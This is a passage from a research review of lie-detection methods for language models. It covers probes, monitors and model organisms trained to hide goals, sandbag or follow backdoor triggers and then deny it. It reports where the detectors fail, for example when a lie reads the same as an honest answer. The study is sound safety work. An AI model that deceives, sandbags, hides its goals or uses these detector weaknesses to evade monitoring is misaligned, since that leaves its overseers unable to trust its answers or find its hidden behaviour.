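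If many lies contained "absolutely", a word count should have detected it. Either the printed examples are unusual or the baseline was too weak. The baseline's scores below 0.5 are close enough to chance that they might just be noise, but the split may also have separated the two answers to the same question. If the honest answer about Dylan was in the training data and the lie was in the test data, shared words such as "highway" would push the baseline toward the wrong label and hide any stylistic signs of lying. A better baseline would keep both answers on the same side of the split, and would include answer length and a text classifier that accounts for word order.

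The entropy test provides evidence about confidence. As described earlier, removing entropy from the scores lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004, so the probes do not work by detecting how uncertain the model is about its next token. The entropies themselves explain why this signal would have been of little use to them:

- On the 4B model, lies in answer to the factual questions had higher entropy than honest answers (3.02 against 2.40).
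- On the 27B model they had lower entropy (0.09 against 0.21).
- On the 1B and 12B models the difference was not significant.

There was no consistent connection between uncertainty and lying for a probe to learn. However, Kumar measured entropy with the logit lens, which converts the activations of a middle layer into predictions as if that layer were the last. Honest answers to the same questions had an average entropy of 11.0 on the 1B model and 0.21 on the 27B model. A gap that large probably reflects the layers more than how sure the models were. The test also doesn't cover how confident an answer sounds. A model can write "absolutely" whatever the entropy of its next token, and a probe could respond to that tone.

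### Length

Kumar did not match the lies and the honest answers for length. *Rift* did test whether length explains its results, though its main detector is not a trained probe. It computes residual rank, which measures how varied the activations are. The activations of all the tokens form a matrix with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ ..., and the residual rank is

1 − (σ₁ + ... + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + ...),

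averaged over the layers. It is close to 0 if eight patterns account for nearly all of the activations. The hypothesis is that a model that lies has to represent both the truth and the lie, which should make its activations more varied.

The prompts that asked for lies were longer than the honest ones because they set up a story in which the true answer was wrong and told the model to stay in character. A longer prompt gives the matrix more rows, which can raise the residual rank, so *Rift* padded the honest prompts in this test with repeated "Note:" tokens. The test used 20 geographical facts and one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

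Padding raised the average residual rank of the honest answers from 0.160 to 0.179, compared with 0.238 for the lies, so length accounted for about a quarter of the original gap. Every lie still scored higher than every honest answer (AUROC 1.0). This is good evidence that the number of prompt tokens does not explain the whole difference.

But the padding may not fully correct for length. Repeated tokens add similar rows, so they should raise the residual rank less than the same number of tokens of ordinary text would. The lying prompts were longer because they contained extra instructions, which are more varied than "Note: Note: Note:". A fairer control would be an equally long story with instructions to stay in character and tell the truth.

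The calculation also includes the prompt's tokens, so the score could be high before the model generates an answer. *Rift* proposes a control that uses only the answer's tokens, but for a different experiment. The same control would help here to separate the effect of the story from the effect of the lie.

Truthful and deceptive answers can differ in length even when their prompts are matched. For *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), researchers generated truthful and deceptive answers to the same prompts and had another model check them. More than 70 per cent of the deceptive answers followed an explicit request for deception, and the deceptive answers were shorter on average. A detector that passes the padding test could therefore still be measuring the length of the answer.

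Padding had mixed effects on the trained probes in *Rift*. A probe trained on English lies about capital cities had an AUROC of 1.000 on Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German ones, with or without padding. *Rift* also tested probes on models other than the one they were trained on, which it made possible by describing each activation by its similarity to the activations for 48 fixed prompts. Transfer between Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2 still worked with padding, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90. But transfer from Qwen2.5 to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, meaning the probe ranked honest answers above lies. Phi-3 seems unusually sensitive to the filler, so it is unclear whether the original success depended on length or the padding created a new problem.

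The lies in the padding tests also shared a template, which raises the same doubt as Kumar's prompts. A probe that transfers easily from geography to history may only be detecting the request to play a fiction game. *Rift* checked this with a bluffing game as a second kind of prompt. Probes trained on one kind of prompt and tested on the other had a mean AUROC of 0.873 within the same model family and 0.821 across families. The template therefore doesn't account for the whole signal, though both kinds of prompt still tell the model to mislead somebody.

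### How much depends on the instruction

The blue-whale design avoids differences in wording and length during training. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes this design. It is the final version of *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes, varying the instruction pair, layer, set of facts and tokens. They tested the probes on three datasets of lies that models told because a prompt instructed them to or a fictional scenario encouraged them to, and calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained.

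| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Natarajan and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of a statement. But such a result is likely when only the instruction differs between the two classes, and it is equally compatible with a probe that recognises instructions. The choice of layer had little effect, unlike in Kumar's results, but the Gemma probes covered only three layers and were not tested on imposed styles.

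The original pair ("honest person" against "deceptive person") can work very well on lies that a prompt explicitly requests, with an AUROC of 0.984 on a game in which the model has to convince a user of something. This is better evidence than Kumar's that a probe can detect instructed lies without having learned their wording, but the probe may still have learned to detect the model's internal representation of an instruction to deceive.

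The original pair did less well on other kinds of deception, with a mean AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets. Natarajan and colleagues looked for better pairs. They first used validation examples from three of the datasets to choose one probe for all ten, which raised the mean to 0.721. Then they wrote pairs for 16 types of deception, such as evasion, exaggeration and bluffing, and picked the best of these probes for each dataset, which raised the mean to 0.797.

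The researchers chose each probe after seeing its results on the test data, so the second figure is an upper limit and some of the gain will be luck. On a dataset of about 200 answers, the best of 16 useless and independent probes would score roughly 0.07 above chance. The real probes are correlated, so luck should matter less. Natarajan and colleagues also repeatedly split each dataset in half and chose the best probe on one half. That probe also came first on the other half in 45 per cent of cases, compared with about 6 per cent for random selection, so the differences between the probes are largely real.

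They also tested whether one can choose the right probe in advance. They generated new examples of each type of deception, and the matching probe beat the original one for 12 of the 16 types but was among the best three for only 8. Knowing the type of deception helps, but it isn't enough to reliably pick the best probe.

Some of the targeted pairs contrast the same markers that a style-invariant probe should ignore. In the bluffing pair, the honest prompt asks the model to express its uncertainty, and the dishonest one tells it to sound certain when it isn't. In the evasion pair, the honest prompt asks for a direct, concise answer, and the dishonest one asks the model to deflect, equivocate or change the subject. These markers are constitutive, like exaggeration, and the probes may detect them in how the model prepares to respond.

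The probes for exaggeration and evasion fell into the same cluster, where the average correlation between scores was 0.85, even though embellishing and avoiding a direct answer are very different ways to talk. Probes from seven control pairs, including jokes and role-play, formed a separate cluster. This suggests that many of the deception probes respond to something common to several kinds of dishonest instruction, and not just to a manner of speaking.

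Style could still explain some of the best results. The evasion probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on new examples, but evasive and direct answers differ in style, so a classifier given only the text might do just as well.

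## Strategic and pressured lies: whether detectors follow surface form

Safety researchers want to detect lies that models weren't instructed to tell, so they also test detectors on models that lie under pressure or to reach a goal. The best-known result is encouraging. Jayabahu reports that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' blue-whale probe, whose training text contains no stylistic differences to learn, has an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception.

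Setting a usable threshold is harder. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that sets the threshold and got 73.2 per cent after correcting it. It is also unclear whether the test answers were strategic deception, and whether they differed from the honest ones in some simpler way.

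### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. They adapt a scale from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators with its body and can't stop doing so. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden, may simply have learned that whining opens the door. A poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something false, and only this kind of deception is strategic. One could test the dog by watching whether it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it does, it is probably repeating a habit. Researchers can run similar tests on a model by changing what its prompt implies about the listener.

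Smith and colleagues discuss a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which then decided on the loan. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured groups in more critical language. This critical tone is a constitutive marker because it carries the hidden information, and a detector that ignored tone would miss it. However, Smith and colleagues suspect that the model isn't planning anything and has only acquired a reflex to be harsher about some nationalities.

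Pressure can also produce false answers that are not meant to fool anyone. One early test prompt asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, claimed that the right answer would help the user build a biological weapon, and requested a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. An answer meant to deceive the user would be unlikely to include that explanation. Smith and colleagues think Gemma may have treated the request for a letter as an instruction not to refuse, and given a wrong answer as a compromise.

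A prompt may even change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, they found it very difficult to make Gemini say otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen may have been an honest error. But when Ren and colleagues' pressure prompts gave Gemini a character to play, one request to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself correctly.

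These cases suggest that detectors could also fail on new kinds of lie because reflexive, role-played and strategic lies may have little in common inside the model. If so, a detector that works perfectly on one kind could miss the others even if it ignores style.

### From one kind of lie to another

The benchmark *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors on different kinds of lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe it as having seven settings, with lies and honest answers from four open-weight models. In one setting, the system prompt tells the model to be honest or deceptive about simple facts. In another, the models have learned to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly whenever the prompt begins with a trigger, such as a formal greeting.

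Cooney and colleagues found that probes and classifiers based on follow-up questions both had near-chance balanced accuracy in many of these settings. Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, so the probes may still have ranked the answers better than chance. Some of the answers labeled as lies can also be recognized without a detector. EleutherAI, a research group, cites one in which the model says Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will now be deceptive, and then says Ankara is in Luxembourg.

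A probe may fail in a new setting even when the activations contain the relevant information. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) compares probes trained on a source dataset with probes trained on each target dataset. Two of the three targets come from the insider-trading scenario, and the third consists of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test of ability.

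| Target | AUROC, trained on source | AUROC, trained on target |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading (confirm) | 0.874 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading (report) | 0.706 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The paper concludes that the source probe learned a direction that doesn't generalise. That may be right, but a probe trained on the target can learn any difference between the two classes there, including style, so the last column doesn't show how well a probe could do by detecting deception alone.

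Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested transfer across more kinds of lie, collecting about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. In one setting, a chess model's prompt includes a warning that a rating above 1200 will lead to its deletion, and the model picks a bad move. In another, a model learns from examples that a star marks the correct answer, then follows a star on a wrong answer and justifies its choice without mentioning the star. Other settings encourage models to agree with a user's mistake or to deny an ability they have.

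Hopkins and colleagues built their detectors by fine-tuning Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer A or B to a question such as "Did you lie?" They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. These detectors can combine information in ways that a linear probe can't, so we can't directly infer from their failures how a probe would do.

Training models on half of the lie types raised their AUROC on those types from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other half, used only for testing, AUROC levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely above what the same models achieved with a prompt and no training. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 from a prompt alone.

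Detectors mostly transferred between lies that were similar on the surface. A detector trained on cases where a model denied that it could handle ASCII worked well on chess sandbagging, which also involves claiming an inability. Detectors trained on factual lies didn't transfer to role-play, and those trained on other lie types almost never caught sandbagging. Combining more datasets didn't help, and most of the improvement from training came within the first 400 examples.

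By contrast, Kumar's probes recovered almost completely after training on four added styles. But Kumar's lies all came from the same instruction to lie, whatever their style, whereas the settings of Hopkins and colleagues vary both what makes the model lie and how the lies sound. Cooney and colleagues also gained nothing from more varied training data. On a test set with 64 lie-inducing prompts, ranging from pressure and role-play to direct orders, replacing the original instruction pair with the varied pairs of Natarajan and colleagues lowered the median balanced accuracy from 0.84 to 0.81.

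### What the fine-tuned detectors learned

Hopkins and colleagues think their detectors learned the surface form of each setting, such as agreement in the sycophancy data and denials of ability in the sandbagging data. They give three reasons why the detectors may have had nothing deeper to learn.

- The model may not know why it gave its answer. If the process that writes the explanation has no information about the star, the explanation is a guess and conceals nothing.
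- Some of the labelled lies may be reflexes. An unsure model may agree with a user because of how the user framed the question, without choosing to mislead anyone.
- A role may change the model's beliefs, as Smith and colleagues suggest. The detector would then learn to recognise a change of context.

Some evidence supports the first explanation. Models were better at judging a transcript when told it came from another AI than when asked whether they themselves had lied, and judging another AI's transcript doesn't require introspection. But Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that the same result would appear if models stayed in character when questioned directly.

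The labels are another source of doubt. Hopkins and colleagues first labelled answers automatically, for instance by checking whether a model changed its answer to agree with the user. GPT-5 then reviewed the labels with full information about each case and changed about 25 per cent of them overall, and 46 per cent for one kind of sycophancy.

The new labels may still contain many errors. GPT-5 agreed with a person on about 82 per cent of the 65 answers that both labelled. As with the failed lies in Kumar's data, wrong labels limit the score of even a perfect lie detector. Its AUROC is 1 − e if a share e of the labels in each class is wrong at random, so it would score about 0.82 if GPT-5 was wrong in every disagreement. The fine-tuned detectors scored 0.95 on familiar lie types, so they may have learned GPT-5's labelling patterns, or cues that correlate with them. However, the sample is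 small, and the person could have been wrong too.

The labels also depended partly on wording. The instructions for GPT-5 list evasion and exaggeration as forms of lying and describe clear, direct communication as truthful. If the evidence is missing and the model expresses uncertainty, GPT-5 must answer "not lie". A detector trained on these labels should benefit from using hedging as a cue, because hedging is part of how the labels are defined.

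Finally, the lies and honest answers may have differed in style. Hopkins and colleagues balanced the number of each, but they don't describe matching them for length or wording. In their printed example of a factual lie, the honest answer is the single word "Yes", while the lie is two sentences long and answers a longer, differently worded question. Their results suggest that detectors follow surface form, in a broad sense that includes the situation and the type of claim, but don't measure how much of the failure comes from style.

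### Averaging over an answer

Many probes average their scores over all the tokens of an answer, so format can affect the result more than the lie does. According to *Position*, Parrack and colleagues warn that honest text around a short deceptive passage may dilute the signal. Suppose a lie raises the score by 1 on four tokens of a 200-token answer. The average rises by only 0.02, while a change in format that raised every token's score by 0.05 would raise the average by 0.05. If the probe averaged only those four tokens, the lie would raise the average by 1 and the format change would still raise it by 0.05.

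Asad and colleagues saw something similar when they averaged activations over whole answers. A few components dominated the averages, and the first tracked answer length. On one model, changing the prompt without changing the label moved the probe as far as changing the label did.

An informal experiment from 2026 tested whether averaging could explain a more severe failure. Probes trained on role-play dialogues had tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than sandbagging ones on five models, with an AUROC between 0.157 and 0.273. The dialogues were free-form, but the sandbagging answers were multiple-choice responses with a fixed structure. Using one of the five models, Llama-3.2-3B, the follow-up compared 912 of these answers with versions that gave the same choice in the sentence "After considering the question, my answer is ..."

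| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original answers | AUROC, fixed template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The template improved the ranking under one averaging rule and worsened it under the other. The difference between the two changes was 0.400 (95 per cent interval 0.350 to 0.448), so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Both probes still scored below 0.5 with the template.

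The experiment doesn't isolate style, because the template also removes the reasoning, shortens the answer and moves the chosen option close to the end. The reasoning was the basis for labelling an answer as sandbagging, so it is unclear whether the one-sentence version still expresses any deception. Each averaging rule also had its own probe, so the two rows differ in the learned direction as well as in the tokens.

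Topic also confounds the results, because most of the deceptive answers were to questions about hazardous knowledge and most of the honest ones were to general exam questions. A score based only on which collection a question came from had an AUROC of 0.946. A probe that gave hazardous topics lower scores would therefore rank nearly all pairs of deceptive and honest answers backwards, whatever their style. The opposite effects of the template appeared within each collection, so topic alone doesn't explain them, but one collection had only 21 deceptive answers and the other only 29 honest ones.

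A shared format is also a poor explanation for the original reversal. As with pirate talk, shifting every score equally would not change their order. The reversal requires something that differs between the two classes, such as the topic or the reasoning. Removing the markup tags made no meaningful difference in earlier tests on other models.

### Holding the surface or the author fixed

Showing that a detector depends on surface form requires changing either the form or the deception while holding the other fixed. *Position* includes honest texts that keep the surface form of deception, and these often set off Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes. The texts include sarcasm, recitation, translations of a deceptive line from the prompt, and false statements by an alien or a medieval peasant that reflect the character's limited knowledge. The false alarms are direct evidence that the probes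 respond to something other than an intention to deceive, but they could be responding to the false content or the fictional setting as much as the style.

In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested whether sandbagging detectors still work when the same model writes both the honest and the deceptive texts. The detectors read text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a piece of text, rather than the activations of the model that wrote it. They caught 89 per cent of the deceptive texts when the honest and deceptive texts came from a mixture of models, but 2 per cent (95 per cent interval 0 to 8) when both came from the same model.

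The detectors had learned to recognise which model wrote the text. They were also highly accurate when Lin and colleagues asked them to separate one model's honest text from another's, with no deception in either. This is the clearest case in which a detector's apparent success came from the habits of the model that wrote the text. Those habits probably include style, but an embedding also captures content, and two models may differ in their errors as well as their style. Recall also depends on the threshold, so a detector with 2 per cent recall could still rank deceptive text above honest text slightly more often than chance.

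Monitors that read transcripts had a comparable weakness. Their suspicion scores rose as the answers became less correct, with a correlation of −0.66. Sandbagging and honest inability both produce wrong answers, so a monitor that equates errors with deception will flag weak models.

Lin and colleagues recommend comparing honest and deceptive text from the same model and checking whether a detector also separates two sets of honest text. They had more success with cross-context consistency, which *Same Question, Different Lies* develops. This method compares a model's answers to several phrasings of the same question. A model that lacks an ability should fail in a consistent way, while one that is pretending has to choose how to fail each time, and its choices may be inconsistent. The method caught 67 per cent of sandbagging at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Because it looks for inconsistency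 within one model's answers, it relies less on the habits that distinguish one model from another.

### What internals add to the text

Even if a probe detects real lies, it may find only those that a reader could spot. Boxo and colleagues (2025) tested this by filtering out revealing text, and found that probes that relied on it did significantly worse. This shows that those probes used the text, but not whether they used its style or its content, because a revealing passage can be either an open admission or a change of tone. Parrack and colleagues compared monitors with and without a probe's scores, which is closer to how people would use a probe.

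In July 2026, EleutherAI entered a lie-detection competition that covered models from three families. The organisers had fine-tuned some of the models to lie in different ways, from the single word "False" to the claim that Somalia is "a delicious type of pasta". Adding information from inside the models raised the average AUROC of EleutherAI's best text-only detector from 0.926 to 0.945.

The text-only detector removes much of the style. A smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, first answers the question. It then rewrites the suspect's reply as a list of factual claims, without persona, emphasis, hedging or filler, and finally judges whether the reply is deceptive. EleutherAI doesn't compare this with a version that keeps the hedges, so it's unclear whether removing them helped. But a detector that relies mainly on checking claims has little need for them. The group noticed, anecdotally, that models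 often deny a true statement at once but hedge or set up the answer for longer before asserting something false.

The gain of 0.019 can't all be attributed to the probe, because EleutherAI also asked each suspect model, for every transcript, whether its reply was honest, and used the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". The probe contributed only when a transcript included tool use and no factual claims that the judge could check. On one of the six combinations of model and dataset, the score instead fell from 0.923 to 0.905.

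EleutherAI trained this probe on lies and honest answers that followed the same instruction to lie, so the probe couldn't use the instruction to tell them apart. The group restricted the probe's role because other probes it had tried were unreliable outside their training data. It later tested five linear probes on a wider collection of deception datasets, and each one gave honest answers higher deception scores than deceptive answers on at least one dataset, by a statistically significant margin. The organisers' probes were also erratic. On the easier of the competition's two datasets, one had an AUROC of 0.950 on Qwen but 0.475 on Nemotron.

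## Detecting a lie when honest and lying answers read the same

Suppose a user asks two chatbots whether they favour a particular cloud provider, and both say no. If a developer has trained one of them to promote a provider called Bird Labs, that model is lying and the other is telling the truth. Both could use the same words, so length, hedging and confidence would not distinguish the lie from the honest answer.

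Hollinsworth and colleagues ran tests similar to this one and reported high AUROCs for their probes. Cooney and colleagues had earlier found probes ineffective on most of the same models, but the two results conflict less than they seem to.

### Models that deny a hidden goal

Both teams used model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known trait. Here the trait is a hidden behaviour that the model denies when asked. If the model doesn't believe it has the trait, the denial may be a reflex rather than a lie.

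Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of earlier organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to hold. For example, one organism that was supposed to think the user was female treated the user as male on 23 per cent of new questions. Llama 3.3 70B, the basis of many earlier organisms, also confessed to hidden traits that nobody had given it on 17.5 to 20 per cent of questions.

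They therefore trained seven new kinds of organism on two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. They wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour and the denial, collected answers under it, and discarded those whose reasoning showed no sign of the belief. Then they fine-tuned the model on the remaining answers without the prompt.

One test of whether the belief carried over to new tasks was to ask the gender organisms to translate a sentence into French, where word endings depend on the speaker's gender. On the newer Qwen model, these organisms showed the intended behaviour in 78 per cent of new cases.

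Hollinsworth and colleagues reused the seven organisms on the newer model and added an eighth, whose system prompt states whether the user is an "enterprise" or a "free" customer. When enterprise customers ask about renting processors, the model steers them towards Bird Labs and denies doing so. With free customers, it behaves like the original model. The same weights can therefore give both groups the same denial, which is a lie only when given to enterprise customers.

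### Training on lies that the context exposes

The probes are trained on FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), a dataset of 163,016 transcripts that contains no hidden goals. Nearly all of the transcripts are labeled from the conversation itself, as when the assistant misquotes a document the user has just supplied. The question is whether a probe trained on these cases also detects lies that the transcript does not expose.

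FIBS controls for length and the number of messages, contains equal numbers of falsehoods and honest answers, and includes many final answers whose wording doesn't reveal whether they are honest. About three quarters of the transcripts extend an existing conversation with a question about it, such as "Did you respond truthfully just now?" A third of the added answers are stock phrases such as "Yes, I was being straight with you." That answer is false after a lie and true after an honest answer, so a probe can't classify it from its words alone. Hollinsworth and colleagues also shortened or restyled 12,140 answers, making some more casual, confident or defensive.

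They trained several kinds of probe on this data. The simplest averages the results of linear probes on six layers, all applied to one token. The axial probe makes the fewest assumptions about how a model represents lying. It is a small neural network, with about 7.6 million parameters for these organisms, that combines the same six layers across all the tokens of the last question and answer.

### Scoring a follow-up question

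To score a denial, Hollinsworth and colleagues remove the model's private reasoning from the transcript. They then add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and write the reply themselves, once as "Yes." and once as "No." The final score is the probe's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No".

After a lie, "Yes" is false and "No" is true, so the difference should be high. After an honest answer, it should be low. Suppose the topic and style of a conversation add c to the probe's score, and a false reply adds another 3:

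| Earlier answer | Score for "Yes" | Score for "No" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | c + 3 | c | 3 |
| Honest | c | c + 3 | −3 |

The difference doesn't depend on c, so hedging would no longer distort the result of a probe that gives higher scores to hedged conversations. But the subtraction removes only effects that are equal for both replies. If a topic makes the probe rate "Yes" as more deceptive than "No", that effect remains. The axial probe's scores are also limited to between −10 and 10, so a large shift may not cancel exactly.

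This method also applies the probe only to the added question and reply, which are identical for lies and honest answers. The denials before them differ because the organisms wrote them freely, and their wording can still affect the score because the model's activations on later tokens depend on earlier ones. A text-only baseline on the denials would help show how much the lying and honest ones differ.

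A simple alternative to a probe, which Hollinsworth and colleagues call self-report, uses the same question and compares the probabilities the model gives to "No" and "Yes" as replies. This works even if the model would still answer "Yes" after lying, as long as "No" is somewhat more likely than it is after an honest answer.

### Results on the eight organisms

The lies are each organism's denials of its own goal, and the honest examples are its denials of the other organisms' goals. The last column shows the share of lies the axial probe catches at a false-alarm rate of at most 2 per cent.

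| Hidden behaviour | Axial probe, AUROC | Self-report, AUROC | Lies the probe catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs to enterprise customers | 0.997 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Steers users away from harming animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Praises Anthropic researchers' work uncritically | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invents citations on AI safety | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promotes itself over other models | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
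| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Gets maths questions in English wrong on purpose | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

The probe's AUROC is between 0.904 and 0.997 on five organisms, but even on these it can miss most of the lies at a low false-alarm rate. For example, it detects only 17 per cent of the self-promoting organism's lies at that rate.

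Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared two organisms that deny the same goal, one lying and one honest. This comparison is the closest match to the two chatbots in the opening example. The axial probe had an AUROC of 0.995 and caught 94 per cent of the lies with 3 per cent false alarms.

Self-report does about as well as the probe overall. Its median AUROC is 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe, and at the same false-alarm limit it catches a median of 39 per cent of lies, against the probe's 40 per cent. Self-report is much better on the gender organisms, while the probe is better on those that flatter researchers or invent citations. The simple linear probes have a median AUROC of 0.90. So detection does not require a large probe, or any probe if the auditor can see the model's token probabilities.

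The Bird Labs organism shows that the probe's result depends on the context of the questioning. When the model talks to free customers, only 2 per cent of its denials of the Bird Labs goal exceed the probe's threshold. This is correct, because the denials are true in that context, but an auditor who questioned the model only as a free customer would miss the goal.

### The organism that the probe missed

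Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest two reasons why the probe fails on the maths organism. In its reasoning, the maths organism tends to write that it is trained to underperform, whereas a gender organism writes that it knows the user's gender, and this difference may cause the probe to fail. Alternatively, the maths organism may not believe that it has the goal when the conversation contains no maths question.

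An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. When used to look for the belief, it had an AUROC of 0.80 on this organism and between 0.85 and 1.00 on the others. The oracle had access to every layer, so the probe's design is not the only cause of the weak result.

They then added a maths question and the organism's own answer before the question about its goal. For the lies, they kept only conversations in which the organism had shown the hidden behaviour. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. They think the example made the model believe it had the goal, so its denial became a lie that the probe could detect.

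But the example also gives a reader who can do the maths grounds for suspicion, because the model now answers a maths question wrongly and then denies underperforming. The probe's training data contains many assistants that vouch for earlier falsehoods, so the rise could come from the wrong answer in the transcript rather than from a change in what the model believes about itself.

There is also evidence that the organism had the belief all along. Cooney and colleagues found that, on 94 per cent of new maths questions, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming. The reasoning that accompanied the lies the probe missed also mentioned the goal, even though the conversation contained no maths. Still, both teams' organisms learned from written reasoning, and a model can imitate such reasoning without believing it.

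If the model really lacks the belief, a lie detector has nothing to detect. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports a related result. Its probes flagged a deceptive model 96 per cent of the time but could not clearly distinguish a "fanatic" model from the unmodified one.

### The answer-key test

In another experiment, which kept the topic the same, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models multiple-choice exam questions and kept the ones a model answered with the same letter ten times out of ten. They then added a note giving the answer key's correct letter. In the honest version, this was the letter the model already believed was correct. In the deceptive version, it was a different letter, and the model argued for it without mentioning the key.

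When asked how the Middle and Upper Palaeolithic differed, Qwen3.5-397B chose C every time. When given a note naming D as the answer, it confidently explained why D was right. The researchers then asked whether it would have given the same answer without the note, and filled in "Yes" as the model's reply. That reply is true in the honest version but false in this deceptive one, because the model chose C without the note. The axial probe scored the deceptive version −0.48 and the honest one −14.81.

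On the Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the axial probe and self-report were both nearly perfect. On three of the other models, including the smallest, the axial probe was better than self-report. With a threshold set on the training data, the probe caught between 53 and 97 per cent of the lies on the larger models and wrongly flagged at most 7 per cent of the honest answers. On the two models with the fewest active parameters, it wrongly flagged at least 20 per cent of the honest answers.

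This test rules out topic as an explanation, but the answers still differ in content. A model that picks the same letter ten times is often right, so someone who knew the correct answer could often spot the deceptive version.

Whether the model lied is also debatable. In the Palaeolithic example, the model's reasoning shows that it treated accepting the key as part of the exercise, and the researchers wrote the false "Yes" themselves. The probe may therefore detect that the model's activations mark a statement as false, whether or not the model would have made that statement itself.

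### Political answers that do read differently

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested probes on 90 politically sensitive questions that models developed in China often answer falsely. All the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. Self-report was less reliable, with AUROCs from 0.70 to 0.96 on the Qwen models.

These results do not show that the probes work without help from the text, because the labels come from the text. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read each answer and scored how deceptive it was, giving high scores to answers that presented the Chinese government's position as the only valid one and low scores to answers that acknowledged independent reporting. The researchers kept only the answers with the highest and lowest scores, which left out 81 to 92 per cent of each model's answers. The answers they kept should be easy to tell apart by reading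 them. Some models may also believe the official position, in which case their answers are errors rather than lies.

### Why Cooney and colleagues found less

Cooney and colleagues' main probe, Did-You-Lie, had a median AUROC of 0.87 on lies that models were prompted to tell, but 0.75 on the team's organisms. Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared it with their axial probe on the organisms both teams had tested. For this comparison, they left the model's reasoning in the transcript and added no follow-up question.

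| | Did-You-Lie probe | Axial probe |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The organism's own true and false answers about which country a city is in | FIBS, mostly text by other sources |
| Activations used | One layer, one token | Six layers, all tokens of the last question and answer |
| Text scored | The organism's own yes or no when asked if it lied | The denial and the reasoning before it |
| Honest examples | Answers to control questions, such as whether the model knows the user's age | Denials of other organisms' goals |
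| Median AUROC | 0.75 | 0.94 |

The architecture explains a good part of the gap. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained single-layer linear probes on FIBS, the median AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 across layers. The rest of the gap, up to 0.11 at the best layer, could come from the training data, the questions, the honest examples or the scoring method. Nobody has tested these separately.

The axial probe also scored its 0.94 on an easier test than the one with identical replies. Both teams kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the hidden goal, so the axial probe often had access to text in which the model planned its denial.

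The Did-You-Lie probe could have learned from its training data to rely partly on the word "yes". Cooney and colleagues told models to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then stand by the lie. They discarded cases in which an honest model falsely confessed, so every "yes" to the question about lying followed a lie. Relying on that word would help little with a model organism that has learned to deny everything. The later paper avoids this problem by writing both replies for the model.

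The shortcut can't be the whole explanation. Cooney and colleagues also tested the probe on an ordinary Qwen model whose system prompt told it to hide its knowledge of the user's gender. This model also denied knowing the gender, but the probe still had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93. They conclude that fine-tuning made the trained organisms harder to detect. The Apollo probe, their copy of the design by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, reached only 0.68 on the prompted model, so it detected this kind of lie poorly even without fine-tuning.

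Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Cooney and colleagues emphasise balanced accuracy with a threshold set on ordinary text, whereas the later paper emphasises AUROC. In the test with identical replies, the axial probe caught a median of 40 per cent of lies with a false-alarm rate of about 2 per cent, which gives a balanced accuracy of (0.40 + 0.98)/2 = 0.69, not far above 0.65. We can't compare the thresholds directly, because Hollinsworth and colleagues set theirs on each organism's own honest answers. Even so, neither probe could justify confidence that a model has no hidden goal.

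### What identical wording does not equalise

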